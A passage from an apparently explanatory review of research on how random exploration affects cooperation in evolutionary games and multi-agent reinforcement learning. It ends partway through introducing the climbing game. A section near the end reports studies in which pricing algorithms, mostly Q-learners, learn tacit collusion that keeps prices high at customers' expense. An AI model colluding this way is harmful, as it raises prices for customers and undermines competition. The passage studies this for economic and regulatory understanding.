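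Frequent exploration makes the loners unnecessary. Each player meets four others in its group, so when more than 10% of the population are punishers, the expected fine exceeds the 0.4 saved by defecting. At an exploration rate of μ, random draws among three strategies keep the share of punishers at μ/3 or higher. Above μ = 0.3, defectors therefore earn less than cooperators, regardless of which strategies players copy. This agrees with the model of Traulsen and colleagues, which has a mostly defecting and a mostly cooperative stable mixture at μ = 0.18, but only the cooperative one at μ = 0.5.

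Cooperators who do not punish benefit most. They exploit the punishers, who give up some of their own payoff to keep defection unprofitable. In a large population at μ = 0.5, the copying rule implies about 58% non-punishing cooperators, 24% punishers and 18% defectors. So 82% of players contribute. If everyone chose at random, 67% would contribute, because two of the three strategies do, so selection adds only 15 percentage points.

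Such high exploration rates also need justification. Traulsen and colleagues point out that about 20% of people contribute in experiments without punishment, although defecting pays more. If they did so only through random draws, μ would have to be about 0.35 in the model. But people may contribute because they want to be fair, and the researchers count emotional reactions and attempts to outwit others as exploration. This estimate may therefore not measure how often people try strategies at random.

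### A few defectors can protect reciprocity

Much lower exploration rates are enough when players meet repeatedly. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated populations of 100 players. Each player's strategy sets how likely it is to cooperate after its partner has cooperated and how likely it is to cooperate after its partner has defected.

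Cooperation is 50% when all updates are random (μ = 1). As μ falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, then jumps to nearly 100% at around μ = 0.1, and drops towards zero again at around μ = 0.0001. Cooperation is highest when μ is between 0.01 and 0.03. If the cost of cooperating is more than half the benefit, players hardly cooperate when exploration is very rare, but they often do at μ = 0.01.

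Tkadlec and colleagues explain the effect with a smaller model of three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of 10%. The benefit of cooperating is 1 and the cost is 0.7. When exploration is rare, generous players occasionally replace the defectors. Unconditional cooperators can then spread by chance, which lets the defectors return. At exploration rates below about 0.4%, nearly everyone defects nearly all the time, but between about 2.5% and 6%, cooperation reaches 90%.

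More frequent exploration shortens the periods of defection because it brings in new reciprocators more often. As in the repeated games with errors, strict reciprocators can outearn defectors with fewer players. With these payoffs, generous players who forgive 10% of defections earn more than defectors only once they make up 26% of the population. Those who forgive just 1% need to make up only 2.4% of the population, or three players in 100, and random draws can easily produce a group that small.

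Exploration also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population, which gives generous players an advantage over unconditional cooperators. In each round with a defector, an unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 by cooperating, while a generous player loses 0.07 on average. If a share z of the population defects, generous players are ahead by 0.63 × z, so they have no lead without defectors.

Tkadlec and colleagues tested this by replacing the unconditional cooperators with a second copy of the defectors. Cooperation then stayed high at all sufficiently low exploration rates, so the collapse under rare exploration depends on unconditional cooperators.

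In further simulations, variation in behaviour also promoted cooperation when players could not pass it on. Action noise can therefore have a similar effect to strategy exploration if it makes some players defect persistently enough for others to notice. Single slips are less useful because they hardly separate generous players from unconditional cooperators.

### Larger populations and a wider range of games

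Nowak found an even stronger effect in populations of 1,000. When selection was strong (β = 100), players in the donation game cooperated nearly all the time at exploration rates between 0.005 and 0.05. At rates below 0.0001, populations spent more time defecting than cooperating. At rates above 0.05, random changes overwhelmed selection and cooperation stayed at an intermediate level. The best populations sustained high cooperation even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

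Exploration can also break up cooperation, depending on population size. In populations of 100, a higher exploration rate shortened both the cooperative and the defecting periods. In populations of 500 or 1,000, it still shortened the defecting periods, but the cooperative periods stayed the same length or became longer. According to Nowak, a large population can contain a varied community of reciprocators, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

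These results depend on how random strategies are generated. Nowak usually set each probability in a new strategy close to 0 in a third of cases, close to 1 in another third, and anywhere in between in the rest. When the probabilities were spread evenly instead, populations reached the maximum payoff in only a few games. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* also found less cooperation in both repeated games and public goods games when some strategies were harder to reach from others by mutation.

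Exploration did not free populations from every bad outcome either. In many snowdrift games, two players earn most by taking turns cooperating. Players who remembered only one round often settled into long periods in which one cooperated while the other defected. Players who swapped roles every round would have earned more, but they could not invade. Populations whose players remembered two rounds did not get stuck this way.

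Exploration has less room to increase cooperation in a population that already cooperates. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports 82.5% cooperation without exploration and 75.6% with exploration at μ = 0.30, in populations of 100 playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The decline could be chance, since there were eight runs per setting and the standard errors were about 4 percentage points. The experiment doesn't contradict the other results, because these populations mostly cooperated even without exploration.

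### When it pays to test a partner

Variation in strategies can make cooperation worthwhile even where a uniform population would always return to defection. Tkadlec and colleagues discuss an older model in which two players know the maximum number of rounds, and the first defection ends the game. A strategy is the number of rounds a player cooperates before it defects. If everyone has the same number, the best reply is to defect one round earlier, so players defect earlier and earlier until everyone defects in the first round.

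With a few persistent cooperators, the calculation changes. Take a game of up to ten rounds with Axelrod's payoffs, and suppose that a share v of the population cooperates throughout while everyone else defects at once. A player that also defects at once earns 5 from a persistent cooperator and 1 from anyone else. A player that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 from a persistent cooperator and nothing from anyone else. Testing the partner is better if

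32v > 5v + (1 − v), or v > 1/28

A player who tests a partner risks losing 1 for a possible gain of 27, so testing is worthwhile if just 3.6% of the population are persistent cooperators. The gain depends on keeping the same partner, because immediate defection would always give a higher payoff if partners changed every round. In the older model's evolutionary simulations, players defected early when mutations were rare and cooperated for longer when mutations were common.

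According to *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation* (2010), when players can leave their partners, variation also makes it worth looking for better ones. Uncooperative players then lose partners, and a good reputation becomes valuable.

In the models with punishment or a known last round, full cooperation is generally unstable, and variation sustains it by changing which behaviour does best. Tkadlec and colleagues note that cooperation is already stable in their model, and exploration helps populations find and keep it. A population that stopped exploring would therefore lose cooperation quickly in the models with punishment or a known last round, but perhaps only slowly in theirs.

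### Signals between neighbours

Song and colleagues tested exploration in a model where players can send a free, non-binding signal before a donation game. A strategy specifies whether to signal, whether to help a partner who signals, and whether to help one who stays silent, which gives eight strategies. Players incur a reasoning cost γ unless they signal and always cooperate, or stay silent and always defect.

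Song and colleagues placed 2,500 players on five types of network. On a square lattice, a small-world network and a random network, players had four neighbours on average. The other two were a well-mixed population and a scale-free network, in which a few players, called hubs, have very many connections. They ran each simulation for 30,000 rounds, with each player updating once per round on average, and measured cooperation over the last 5,000. They varied μ from 0.00001 to about 0.18, and drew γ and the cost of helping, expressed as c/(b − c), at random between 0 and 0.3.

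On the lattice, small-world and random networks, average cooperation peaked near μ = 0.001, fell at higher rates, and then climbed towards one half as behaviour became random. Cooperation chosen by chance explains the final climb but not the peak, because at μ = 0.001 random draws supply only about 0.05 percentage points of cooperation.

Four strategies produce the peak. The table gives the payoff to the player on the left in one meeting, in units of b − c, the gain from mutual cooperation. The game is one that Song and colleagues examined closely, with c/(b − c) = 0.02 and γ = 0.1.

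| Strategy | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a specious cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector: silent, helps nobody | 0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Conditional cooperator: signals, helps only those who signal | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator: signals, helps everyone | −0.02 | 1 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Specious cooperator: silent, helps only the silent | −0.12 | −0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |

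When a population starts with all defectors, strategies replace one another in a cycle. A lone conditional cooperator on a lattice earns −0.4 from its four neighbours, who each earn 0. A neighbour that compares itself with this player copies it only 1.8% of the time. But if one does, the two conditional cooperators recognise each other's signal and earn 0.6 each, and nearly every neighbour that then compares itself with them copies them.

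Unconditional cooperators come next, because they avoid the reasoning cost. They do best inside a cluster with conditional cooperators around the edge. Conditional cooperators earn less beside a defector than unconditional cooperators do (−0.1 compared with −0.02), but they protect the cluster because the defector beside them gets nothing, so no agent has a reason to copy it.

Specious cooperators then exploit the unconditional cooperators. They also help each other, which lets them spread through the cluster. Finally, defectors exploit the specious cooperators, and the cycle starts again.

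The exploration rate determines how long a population waits for the next cycle. By the figures above, about one in 55 lone conditional cooperators finds an imitator before disappearing. At μ = 0.001, random draws produce a conditional cooperator about once every three rounds, so a new cluster should start after about 180 rounds. At μ = 0.00001, the wait is about 18,000 rounds, more than half the simulation. Song and colleagues found that populations of defectors stayed trapped at this rate.

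At μ = 0.0001, cooperation spread widely once it started, but long periods of defection separated the waves. At 0.01 and above, new strategies appeared everywhere at once and broke up the clusters before they could grow. The peak was near 0.001, where new strategies appeared often enough to shorten the waits but rarely enough to let large clusters form.

This also explains why the well-mixed population gained almost nothing. Without neighbourhoods, two conditional cooperators rarely meet, and at γ = 0.1 they earn more than defectors only once they make up about 10% of the population, which is 250 players rather than the two neighbours needed on the lattice. Random draws supply each strategy at a rate of only μ/8, or about 2% at the highest μ tested. Exploration can still help a well-mixed population if the players meet repeatedly, as in the simulations of Tkadlec and colleagues, because a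 few strict reciprocators can then be enough.

On the scale-free network, cooperation was nearly perfect without exploration and declined steadily as the exploration rate μ rose. Song and colleagues suspect that random changes disrupt the cooperative hubs, whose behaviour affects many neighbours. They call the best exploration rate "universal" in their summary, but in two of their five networks cooperation does not peak at an intermediate rate.

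The peak also disappears if helping or reasoning reduces a player's payoff too much. When the reduction from reasoning is large, the conditional strategies die out and leave only plain cooperators and defectors. The researchers add that their networks never change, players can send only one kind of signal, and everyone explores at the same rate. They did not test whether the best rate stays near 0.001 in larger populations. Many earlier models could not have revealed the peak because they fixed μ at a very low value. For example, *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), which also places eight strategies on a lattice, used 0.00001.

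### When exploration harms cooperation

In *How Mutation Alters Fitness of Cooperation in Networked Evolutionary Games*, Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) studied networks of agents that had no conditional strategies and simply cooperated or defected. They found that mutation always hindered the evolution of cooperation, whatever the network and the number of cooperators. Cooperators in such a network survive by having cooperative neighbours. When a random mutation puts a defector inside a cluster of cooperators, the defector profits from its neighbours, and they copy it.

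How much random strategy choice harms cooperation depends on the temptation to defect. In the grid model of *Robustness and fragility*, random choice in 5% of updates nearly wiped out cooperation when a defector earned 1.85 from a cooperator. When a defector earned 1.3, more than half of the players could cooperate in the long run at the same rate of random choice, despite three other changes that had each also destroyed cooperation at 1.85.

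Exploration can also help or harm cooperation when players rely on reputations. *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* compares rules for deciding who has a good reputation. High exploration rates increased cooperation under two of them, "image score" and "simple standing", and reduced it under "stern judging" and "shunning". Helping somebody with a bad reputation earns a player a good reputation under the first two rules and a bad one under the other two. Exploration constantly creates players with bad reputations, so under stern judging and shunning, many cooperators may get bad reputations for helping them.

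### Random payoffs instead of random strategies

Cooperators can also persist when nobody explores but payoffs vary at random. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied a well-mixed population in which one random shock per generation affects all players' payoffs at once. For example, a good season might make mutual cooperation more valuable for everyone. The luck of meeting a particular partner, by contrast, affects one player at a time.

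In their model, the share x of cooperators changes in proportion to

x × (1 − x) × [D + (1/2 − x) × F²]

where D is the cooperators' average lead in payoff (negative in a prisoner's dilemma) and F measures how differently the shocks affect cooperators and defectors. The second term is positive while cooperators are in the minority. If it is large enough, it stops defectors from taking over completely. Once cooperators make up half the population it no longer helps them, so in a prisoner's dilemma they always remain a minority.

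Wang and colleagues give an example with R = 1, S = −1, T = 8 and P = 0, in which the shocks are proportional to the payoffs. At the selection strength used in their simulations (0.1), the formula implies that everybody ends up defecting unless the standard deviation of each payoff is at least 3.9 times its average. Between 3.9 and 4.5 times, the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start. Above 4.5 times, cooperators and defectors always coexist. These fluctuations are so extreme that payoffs would often change sign, but Wang and colleagues note that smaller shocks are enough if selection is stronger.

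The example is also unusual for a prisoner's dilemma because one cooperator and one defector together earn 7, while two cooperators earn only 2, so a mixed population can do better than a fully cooperative one. But coexistence doesn't depend on this. In a donation game with a cost of 1, the same formula gives coexistence once the standard deviation exceeds 4.5 times the average payoff.

Unlike exploration, random payoffs cannot bring back a strategy that has disappeared. In Wang and colleagues' model, they also have no effect if players copy by pairwise comparison, as in the Fermi rule, because equal shocks for and against cooperators cancel out. They do have an effect when players choose role models from the whole population in proportion to fitness. A favourable shock then raises a rare strategy's share by a larger factor than a common one's, because a shock to a common strategy raises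 the population's average fitness much more.

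## Does exploration help separate learners to cooperate?

Separate learners do not copy other agents, but a random move by one agent can change what both it and its partner learn. Most studies of such learners in social dilemmas use Q-learning or a similar algorithm, and the agents do not share a network or a reward.

### Learning only from the action taken

A Q-learner without memory is always in the same situation when it plays a prisoner's dilemma, so it needs only two estimates. Suppose it rates cooperation at 20 and defection at 15, learns at a rate of α = 0.1 and weighs the future at γ = 0.9. The update is then

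new Q(a) = old Q(a) + 0.1 × [reward + 0.9 × 20 − old Q(a)]

The payoffs are again 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for a lone defector, 0 for a lone cooperator and 1 for mutual defection. If the learner cooperates, its estimate for cooperation rises to 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 18 − 20) = 20.1 when the partner also cooperates and falls to 19.8 when the partner defects. If the learner randomly tries defection against a cooperating partner, its estimate for defection rises to 15 + 0.1 × (4 + 18 − 15) = 15.7. Defecting earned 4 instead of 3, but the learner's estimate for cooperation is still much higher.

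Rare exploration delays a learner's discovery that defection is more rewarding. With steady cooperation, the estimate for cooperation approaches 3/(1 − γ) = 30. The estimate for defection starts at 15 and overtakes it after about 27 defections against a cooperating partner. At ε = 0.1, a learner defects by chance in 5% of rounds, so this takes about 540 rounds, compared with about 5,400 at ε = 0.01.

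Exploration also helps a pair of learners return to cooperation after both defect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza found that memoryless Q-learners alternate between cooperation and defection when the gain from mutual cooperation is large. After a while, the learners rate defection higher and both defect. Their rewards drop, their estimates of defection's value fall quickly, and they return to cooperation. They are not retaliating, because they don't remember what their partner did.

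The return to cooperation depends on the estimate for cooperation staying high while both players defect. At ε = 0.1, a defecting learner updates its estimate for defection 19 times as often as its estimate for cooperation, which hardly changes. At ε = 0.5, the ratio is only three to one, and each random cooperation brings a reward of 0, so both estimates fall together. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) reports that Banchio and Mantegazza derived an exploration rate above which the learners settle on defection.

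A learner would avoid this mistake if it could also work out what the other action would have earned. It could then update both estimates after each round, using the same value for the future in both, and the gap between them would move a tenth of the way towards the difference in payoff. Defection always earns exactly 1 more in this game, so the learner would end up rating defection higher by 1. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that updating both estimates in every round prevents cooperation.

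In the very long run, however, rare exploration can lead to defection. According to Conjeaud, Dolgopolov proved in 2024 that as the exploration rate ε shrinks towards zero, two ε-greedy learners in a prisoner's dilemma eventually spend nearly all their time in mutual defection. Softmax choice allows some cooperation, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. The proof describes a limit, whereas the simulations keep exploration constant and stop after a finite time.

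### Learners that remember one round

Besides overrating cooperation, a learner with memory can learn to reciprocate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022) showed this with pairs of agents that remember both players' last moves. Each agent keeps separate estimates of each move's value for the four possible outcomes of the last round. The learning rule differs slightly from Q-learning in that it uses the average value of the agent's next move, including random moves, instead of the highest value. Each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.

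Only three rules can be stable when both agents use them and rarely explore: always defecting, a form of grim trigger that cooperates only after mutual cooperation, and win-stay, lose-shift. Only win-stay, lose-shift reliably restores cooperation after a random move.

For win-stay, lose-shift to be stable, the agents must care enough about the future. Without exploration, a player who defects on such a partner gains T − 1 at once and loses 1 in the next round, when both defect. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if γ exceeds T − 1. With exploration, the condition becomes

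γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

This gives the following minimum values of γ for the two games that Barfuss and Meylahn studied.

| Exploration rate ε | T = 1.5, S = −0.2 | T = 1.25, S = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Always defecting is stable at every setting, so agents may fail to reach cooperation even when it is stable too. Barfuss and Meylahn calculated how often agents would reach it if they had perfect information about their average rewards and their partner's current rule. Slow learning helps even with this information. With a learning rate of 1, where each update completely replaces the old estimate, at most one starting point in 64 leads to win-stay, lose-shift. With the learning and exploration rates both below 0.1 and γ at 0.99, up to 40–50% of 250 random starting points do.

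Real learners have only a sample of experience, so luck affects their estimates. To study this, Barfuss and Meylahn let agents collect a batch of rounds before each update and learn from the averages. A batch of one round is ordinary learning, and an infinitely large batch is equivalent to the calculation with perfect information. They did 1,000 runs with batches of 4,096 rounds in one game and 2,048 in the other. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to over 80%, about twice the highest share with perfect information.

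These runs used a learning rate of 0.3 and an exploration rate of 0.1. At such a high learning rate, more than half of the starting points lead to constant defection with perfect information, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the benefit of luck. The 80% counts pairs that have learned the cooperative rule, not cooperative moves. At this exploration rate, two win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate in about 86% of their moves. If the other 20% of pairs always try to defect, about 70% of all moves are cooperative.

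High cooperation also took a long time to develop, about 100,000 rounds when the agents learned in batches and about a million when they learned after every round. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that some earlier experiments produced little cooperation because they were too short or used an unsuitable amount of exploration. In further runs, an exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation and a rate of 0.03 slowed learning. Exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2 worked well with learning rates in the same range and batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds.

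### Why luck in learning differs from random moves

Exploration keeps disturbing a pair even after it has learned to cooperate. At ε = 0.1, at least one of two agents makes the wrong move in about 10% of rounds. At ε = 0.3, this happens in 28% of rounds, and two win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate in only 67% of their moves. Restoring cooperation becomes less beneficial because another random move soon interrupts it.

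A lucky or unlucky sample changes an agent's estimates of how good each action is. If the change is large enough to reverse the ranking of two actions, the agent follows a new rule until later experience corrects it. These changes resemble strategy exploration more than action noise, and they can move a pair of agents out of mutual defection without adding random moves once the pair cooperates.

Fluctuations could push a pair toward or away from cooperation, but not with equal likelihood. Suppose two agents always try to defect, with ε = 0.1 and batches of 4,096 rounds. Both cooperate by chance in about 10 rounds per batch, and each agent cooperates again in the next round only about once in every two batches. It therefore has one observation or none from which to estimate what happens when it continues mutual cooperation. Agents in a win-stay, lose-shift pair visit all four situations often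 and collect about 10 observations or more for every action in each. Their estimates should be more accurate, so chance errors should make them abandon their rule less often.

This fits Barfuss and Meylahn's explanation that win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than constant defection and grim trigger when learning is noisy. In their runs, the shares of those two rules first grew and then declined, while win-stay, lose-shift kept spreading. They had no mathematical theory of these fluctuations, and they tested only ε-greedy choice.

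A proof for a related case also relies on low exploration. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) considers a Q-learner that plays against itself and remembers one round. If its learning rate is small enough and it explores little, the learner reaches win-stay, lose-shift with high probability. In one example, it does so after starting from constant defection. The condition that keeps this rule stable is harder to satisfy when the exploration rate ε is larger.

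### How random choices help a pair leave defection

Two learners may also need random moves to try cooperation at the same time. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) simulates agents that learn to predict how each outcome follows from the last and choose the action whose predicted outcomes suit them best. (Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as forms of inference.) At first, both agents expect to gain from defection. Repeated mutual defection weakens this expectation, and eventually both try cooperating.

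Without random choice, two agents with the same learning rate change their behaviour in the same round. They switch back and forth together for a while, learn that defection only leads to mutual defection, and settle on win-stay, lose-shift. If their learning rates differ, the faster learner tries cooperation while the slower one is still defecting. The faster learner then learns that cooperation brings the worst outcome, while the slower one learns that defection brings the best. Many such pairs remain stuck in defection.

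When Demekas and colleagues let the agents sometimes choose the action they rated lower, more combinations of learning rates led to cooperation. The agents could then happen to cooperate at the same time and learn from the result. Cooperation was still most common between agents with similar learning rates.

Exploration that gets learners out of defection does not necessarily keep them out. In the simulations of *Learned Collusion* (2023), Q-learners that experimented a lot left mutual defection, but their cooperation did not last. They kept falling into disorganised periods in which one cooperated while the other defected, or both defected. Their value estimates dropped until cooperation no longer looked worthwhile, and a long period of defection followed.

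An intermediate amount of exploration can solve both problems if cooperation is already a good reply to cooperation. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two learners play a donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1 while their environment is prosperous. If either learner defects, the environment is ruined and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. The learners use a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and the exploration setting η acts as a temperature.

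The threat of ruin turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. If both agents cooperate at the same rate, the model's equations imply that cooperation has the higher long-run value once this rate exceeds about 48%. Completely random agents cooperate 50% of the time, just above the threshold. Enough exploration therefore pulls defectors to the point where cooperation begins to pay, and learning does the rest. The equations give these stable rates of cooperation in the prosperous state:

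| Temperature η | Stable rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

Geng and colleagues found that about half of the possible starting policies lead to cooperation at η = 0.5, and all of them do at η = 1.5. At higher temperatures, exploration also weakens the preference for cooperation. The agents in this analysis know the true values of their actions, so exploration helps by keeping them from settling on defection, not by giving them new information.

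Much of this success depends on the threshold being just below one half. In a game where cooperation is worthwhile only once 70% of moves are cooperative, random behaviour would leave the agents below the threshold. Geng and colleagues add that random single actions may not help with tasks that require a coherent sequence of actions, such as a language model writing a program, and can disrupt them.

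### Groups that share a public good

In larger groups, one agent's random defection can disrupt cooperation with several partners at once. In *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Barbosa, Costa and colleagues studied groups of five in which each agent can pay 1 into a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all five, so a contributor gets back only 0.4 of its payment. The agents learned for 20,000 rounds and then played 1,000 more without learning. The researchers measured cooperation in the last 100 rounds and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

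With agents that remembered their own last move and what most of the others did, cooperation ranged from under 10% to almost 80%, depending on the exploration rate. Less exploration led to more cooperation. At ε = 0.01, an agent changed its rule 105 times on average while learning, compared with 3.8 times at 0.001. Frequent changes give the other agents little chance to adapt to any rule. (Exploring agents in this study always took the lower-rated action, so 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 in the usual definition.)

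Low exploration alone was not enough, since the standard setting of ε = 0.001 gave only 35% cooperation. The best result, just over 80%, came from agents that knew how many others had contributed and learned a probability of contributing in each situation. These agents also tried more alternatives than the standard agents, changing their rules 25 times on average. Barbosa and colleagues attribute their success to how they recover when cooperation collapses. When nobody has contributed, each agent contributes with a probability of about 58%, which soon restarts cooperation.

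These groups usually settle with four contributors and one free-rider. In that situation, contributors keep contributing 99.95% of the time, while the free-rider starts contributing less than 2% of the time. Each contributor earns 0.6 per round and the free-rider earns 1.6. If all five contributed, each would earn 1. So learning produces stable exploitation along with high cooperation.

Softmax learners without memory seem to need more randomness. In the public goods simulations in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024), raising the temperature first increased contributions and then lowered them towards one half. Agents with a very low temperature tended to settle too early on whichever action gave high rewards at first.

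Another of their experiments shows how far such agents can be from the correct estimates. Contributing reduced an agent's own payoff by a net 0.1, yet groups of five contributed up to 85% of the time after 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.5. Agents with correct estimates would contribute only 45% of the time. The agents were therefore neither acting at random nor responding well to the others. They contributed this often when they learned fast and gave little weight to the future, the opposite of what helps agents with memory cooperate in the studies of Barbosa and colleagues and of Barfuss and Meylahn. This makes sense because memoryless agents cannot reward a partner later for cooperating now.

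Results are mixed for agents with fixed neighbours. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation on a lattice almost disappears when γ is 0.7 or lower, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation in a spatial prisoner's dilemma is most vulnerable at intermediate exploration rates. Some of the apparent recovery at very high rates may be random cooperation. Cooperation increased when each agent adjusted its exploration rate according to differences in reputation between neighbours.

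By contrast, in *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026), cooperation stays between about 80% and 84% for all values of ε from 0 to 1. The simulated firms explore different ways of making decisions instead of choosing directly between cooperation and defection. A random choice among ways of deciding need not lead to a random action, which may explain why even ε = 1 changes cooperation so little.

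### Random partners and random movement

Random pairing can help agents cooperate even without added exploration in their choices. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) studied 50 agents that adjust their probabilities of cooperating to raise their own long-run reward. Pairs play an entire repeated game in each round of learning, and the pairs either stay the same or change at random after every update.

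In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, fixed pairs soon learned to defect. With random partners, the population also moved towards defection at first but then became cooperative. Results were similar in three other social dilemmas. In one, where mutual defection damages the environment, fixed pairs learned to cooperate about two-thirds of the time, while randomly paired agents reached full cooperation. Random pairing still helped when agents estimated the direction of improvement from 250 rounds of play instead of calculating it exactly.

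Merrill and McAvoy varied the population from 2 to 50 agents, with 25 runs at each size, and found that about 10 agents were enough for consistent cooperation. The agents also had to behave differently enough from one another at the start. Agents controlled by neural networks often failed to sustain cooperation when their initial strategies were too moderate. Merrill and McAvoy emphasise agents that keep cooperating after a defection, which gives others a way back to cooperation, and a fixed pair without such an agent cannot meet one.

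Earlier studies found that randomly chosen partners lead Q-learners to defect. In those studies, partners might meet for only one round, with no time to return a favour. Merrill and McAvoy's agents change partners between repeated games, not between moves, so each can respond to what its current partner does. Merrill and McAvoy also suggest that Q-learning itself or too little training may explain the earlier failures.

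Learning can also leave a population worse off than random action. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators always produce a resource, which lowers their own payoff, and defectors never produce it. Agents learn only whether to stay, move left or move right, and crowding lowers each agent's payoff. Exploration fell from 0.3 to 0.01 during training. Zhang and Zhao then stopped the learning and measured the agents' total payoff.

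| Who learned | Total payoff | Cost of crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; all moved at random | 2,199 | 352 |
| Defectors only | 2,205 | 344 |
| Cooperators only | 1,759 | 858 |
| Both at the same rate | 1,977 | 576 |
| Both, cooperators four times as fast | 1,599 | 967 |

Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches and gathered there, but this mainly made the patches more crowded and hardly changed the total benefit from the resource. The payoff fell by 20% when only cooperators learned and by 27% in the worst condition shown. Random movement kept agents spread out but brought no advantage itself, as agents that never moved had the same total payoff. When Zhang and Zhao penalized learners for crowding others, much of the loss disappeared.

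### Cooperation that makes customers pay more

Cooperation between learners can harm outsiders, as when pricing programs keep prices high. A seller that doesn't undercut its rival gives up some sales, which helps the rival. When both sellers do this, both benefit and customers pay more. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) started much of the current debate with simulations in which Q-learners that remembered past prices learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the pattern that kept prices up. When one program cut its price, the other did the same, and both then slowly returned to the higher price.

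Programs may keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting leads to punishment, or because they have not explored enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Conjeaud cites simulations by Abada and Lambin (2022) in which high prices depend on low exploration, as they do in Banchio and Mantegazza's theory. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also describes work in which Q-learners with enough ε-greedy exploration do not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* discusses programs that keep too little information to make threats but still charge high prices when their ability to explore is limited. Two identical programs with no randomness always change their prices together, so they never observe what happens when only one of them undercuts.

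Pricing programs without memory can reach high prices, so high prices don't require threats. Threats may still matter for programs with memory, which can have both learned to punish and explored too little. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms have a positive probability of locking into high prices forever, without communication or punishment. The guaranteed minimum for this probability rises with less exploration, faster learning and larger profits from high prices. Regulators who test only for punishment can miss such cases.

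Firms choose their own exploration rates, so they may not adopt more exploration as a remedy. Conjeaud's paper (August 2026 version) treats this choice as a game between two firms with memoryless Q-learners. If one program never explores and the other does, both end up rating the competitive action highest. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the program that never explores then earns 1 + 3ε/2 per round and the other earns 1 − ε/2, or 1.3 and 0.9 at ε = 0.2. The explorer's random cooperation benefits its rival. If neither explores, some starting estimates lead to lasting cooperation. Conjeaud proves that whenever neither firm can gain by changing its exploration rate, both earn more than under ordinary competition.

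Conjeaud also simulated two sellers with 15 possible prices, using 40 exploration rates for each seller and running every combination 50 times for two million rounds. Prices were most collusive at moderate exploration rates. In one stable outcome neither firm explored, and in another both explored more than was best for their joint profit. A firm that explores more discovers sooner that undercutting is profitable and can exploit a rival that hasn't yet learned this. Competition over exploration rates therefore lowers prices somewhat but does not eliminate collusion.

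Firms can also end up with high prices when they explore independently. Earlier models produced high prices when firms' random price changes were correlated. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies firms that estimate demand from past sales with an incorrect model and then set the price that looks best. As the firms estimate and adjust, their prices become correlated, and this drives prices above the competitive level.

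It is less clear how much of this happens in real markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites margin increases of 9–28% after German petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but notes that researchers cannot tell from existing data which features of the programs or markets were responsible. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. It also describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when researchers moved learned pricing rules from the training environment to the market. Rules that worked with their training partners did not necessarily work with others.

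## How does one agent's exploration affect what the others learn?

When all members of a team receive the same reward, none of them can exploit the others, so they don't face the temptations of a social dilemma. Exploration can still keep them from cooperating, though. Suppose one agent makes a random move and spoils a joint effort. Its teammates receive the same bad reward and, not knowing that the move was random, lower their estimates of the value of actions that were right.

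### A good plan that needs both partners

This effect is easy to calculate in the climbing game, a small game that Claus and Boutilier devised in 1998. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) uses it to compare learning methods. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

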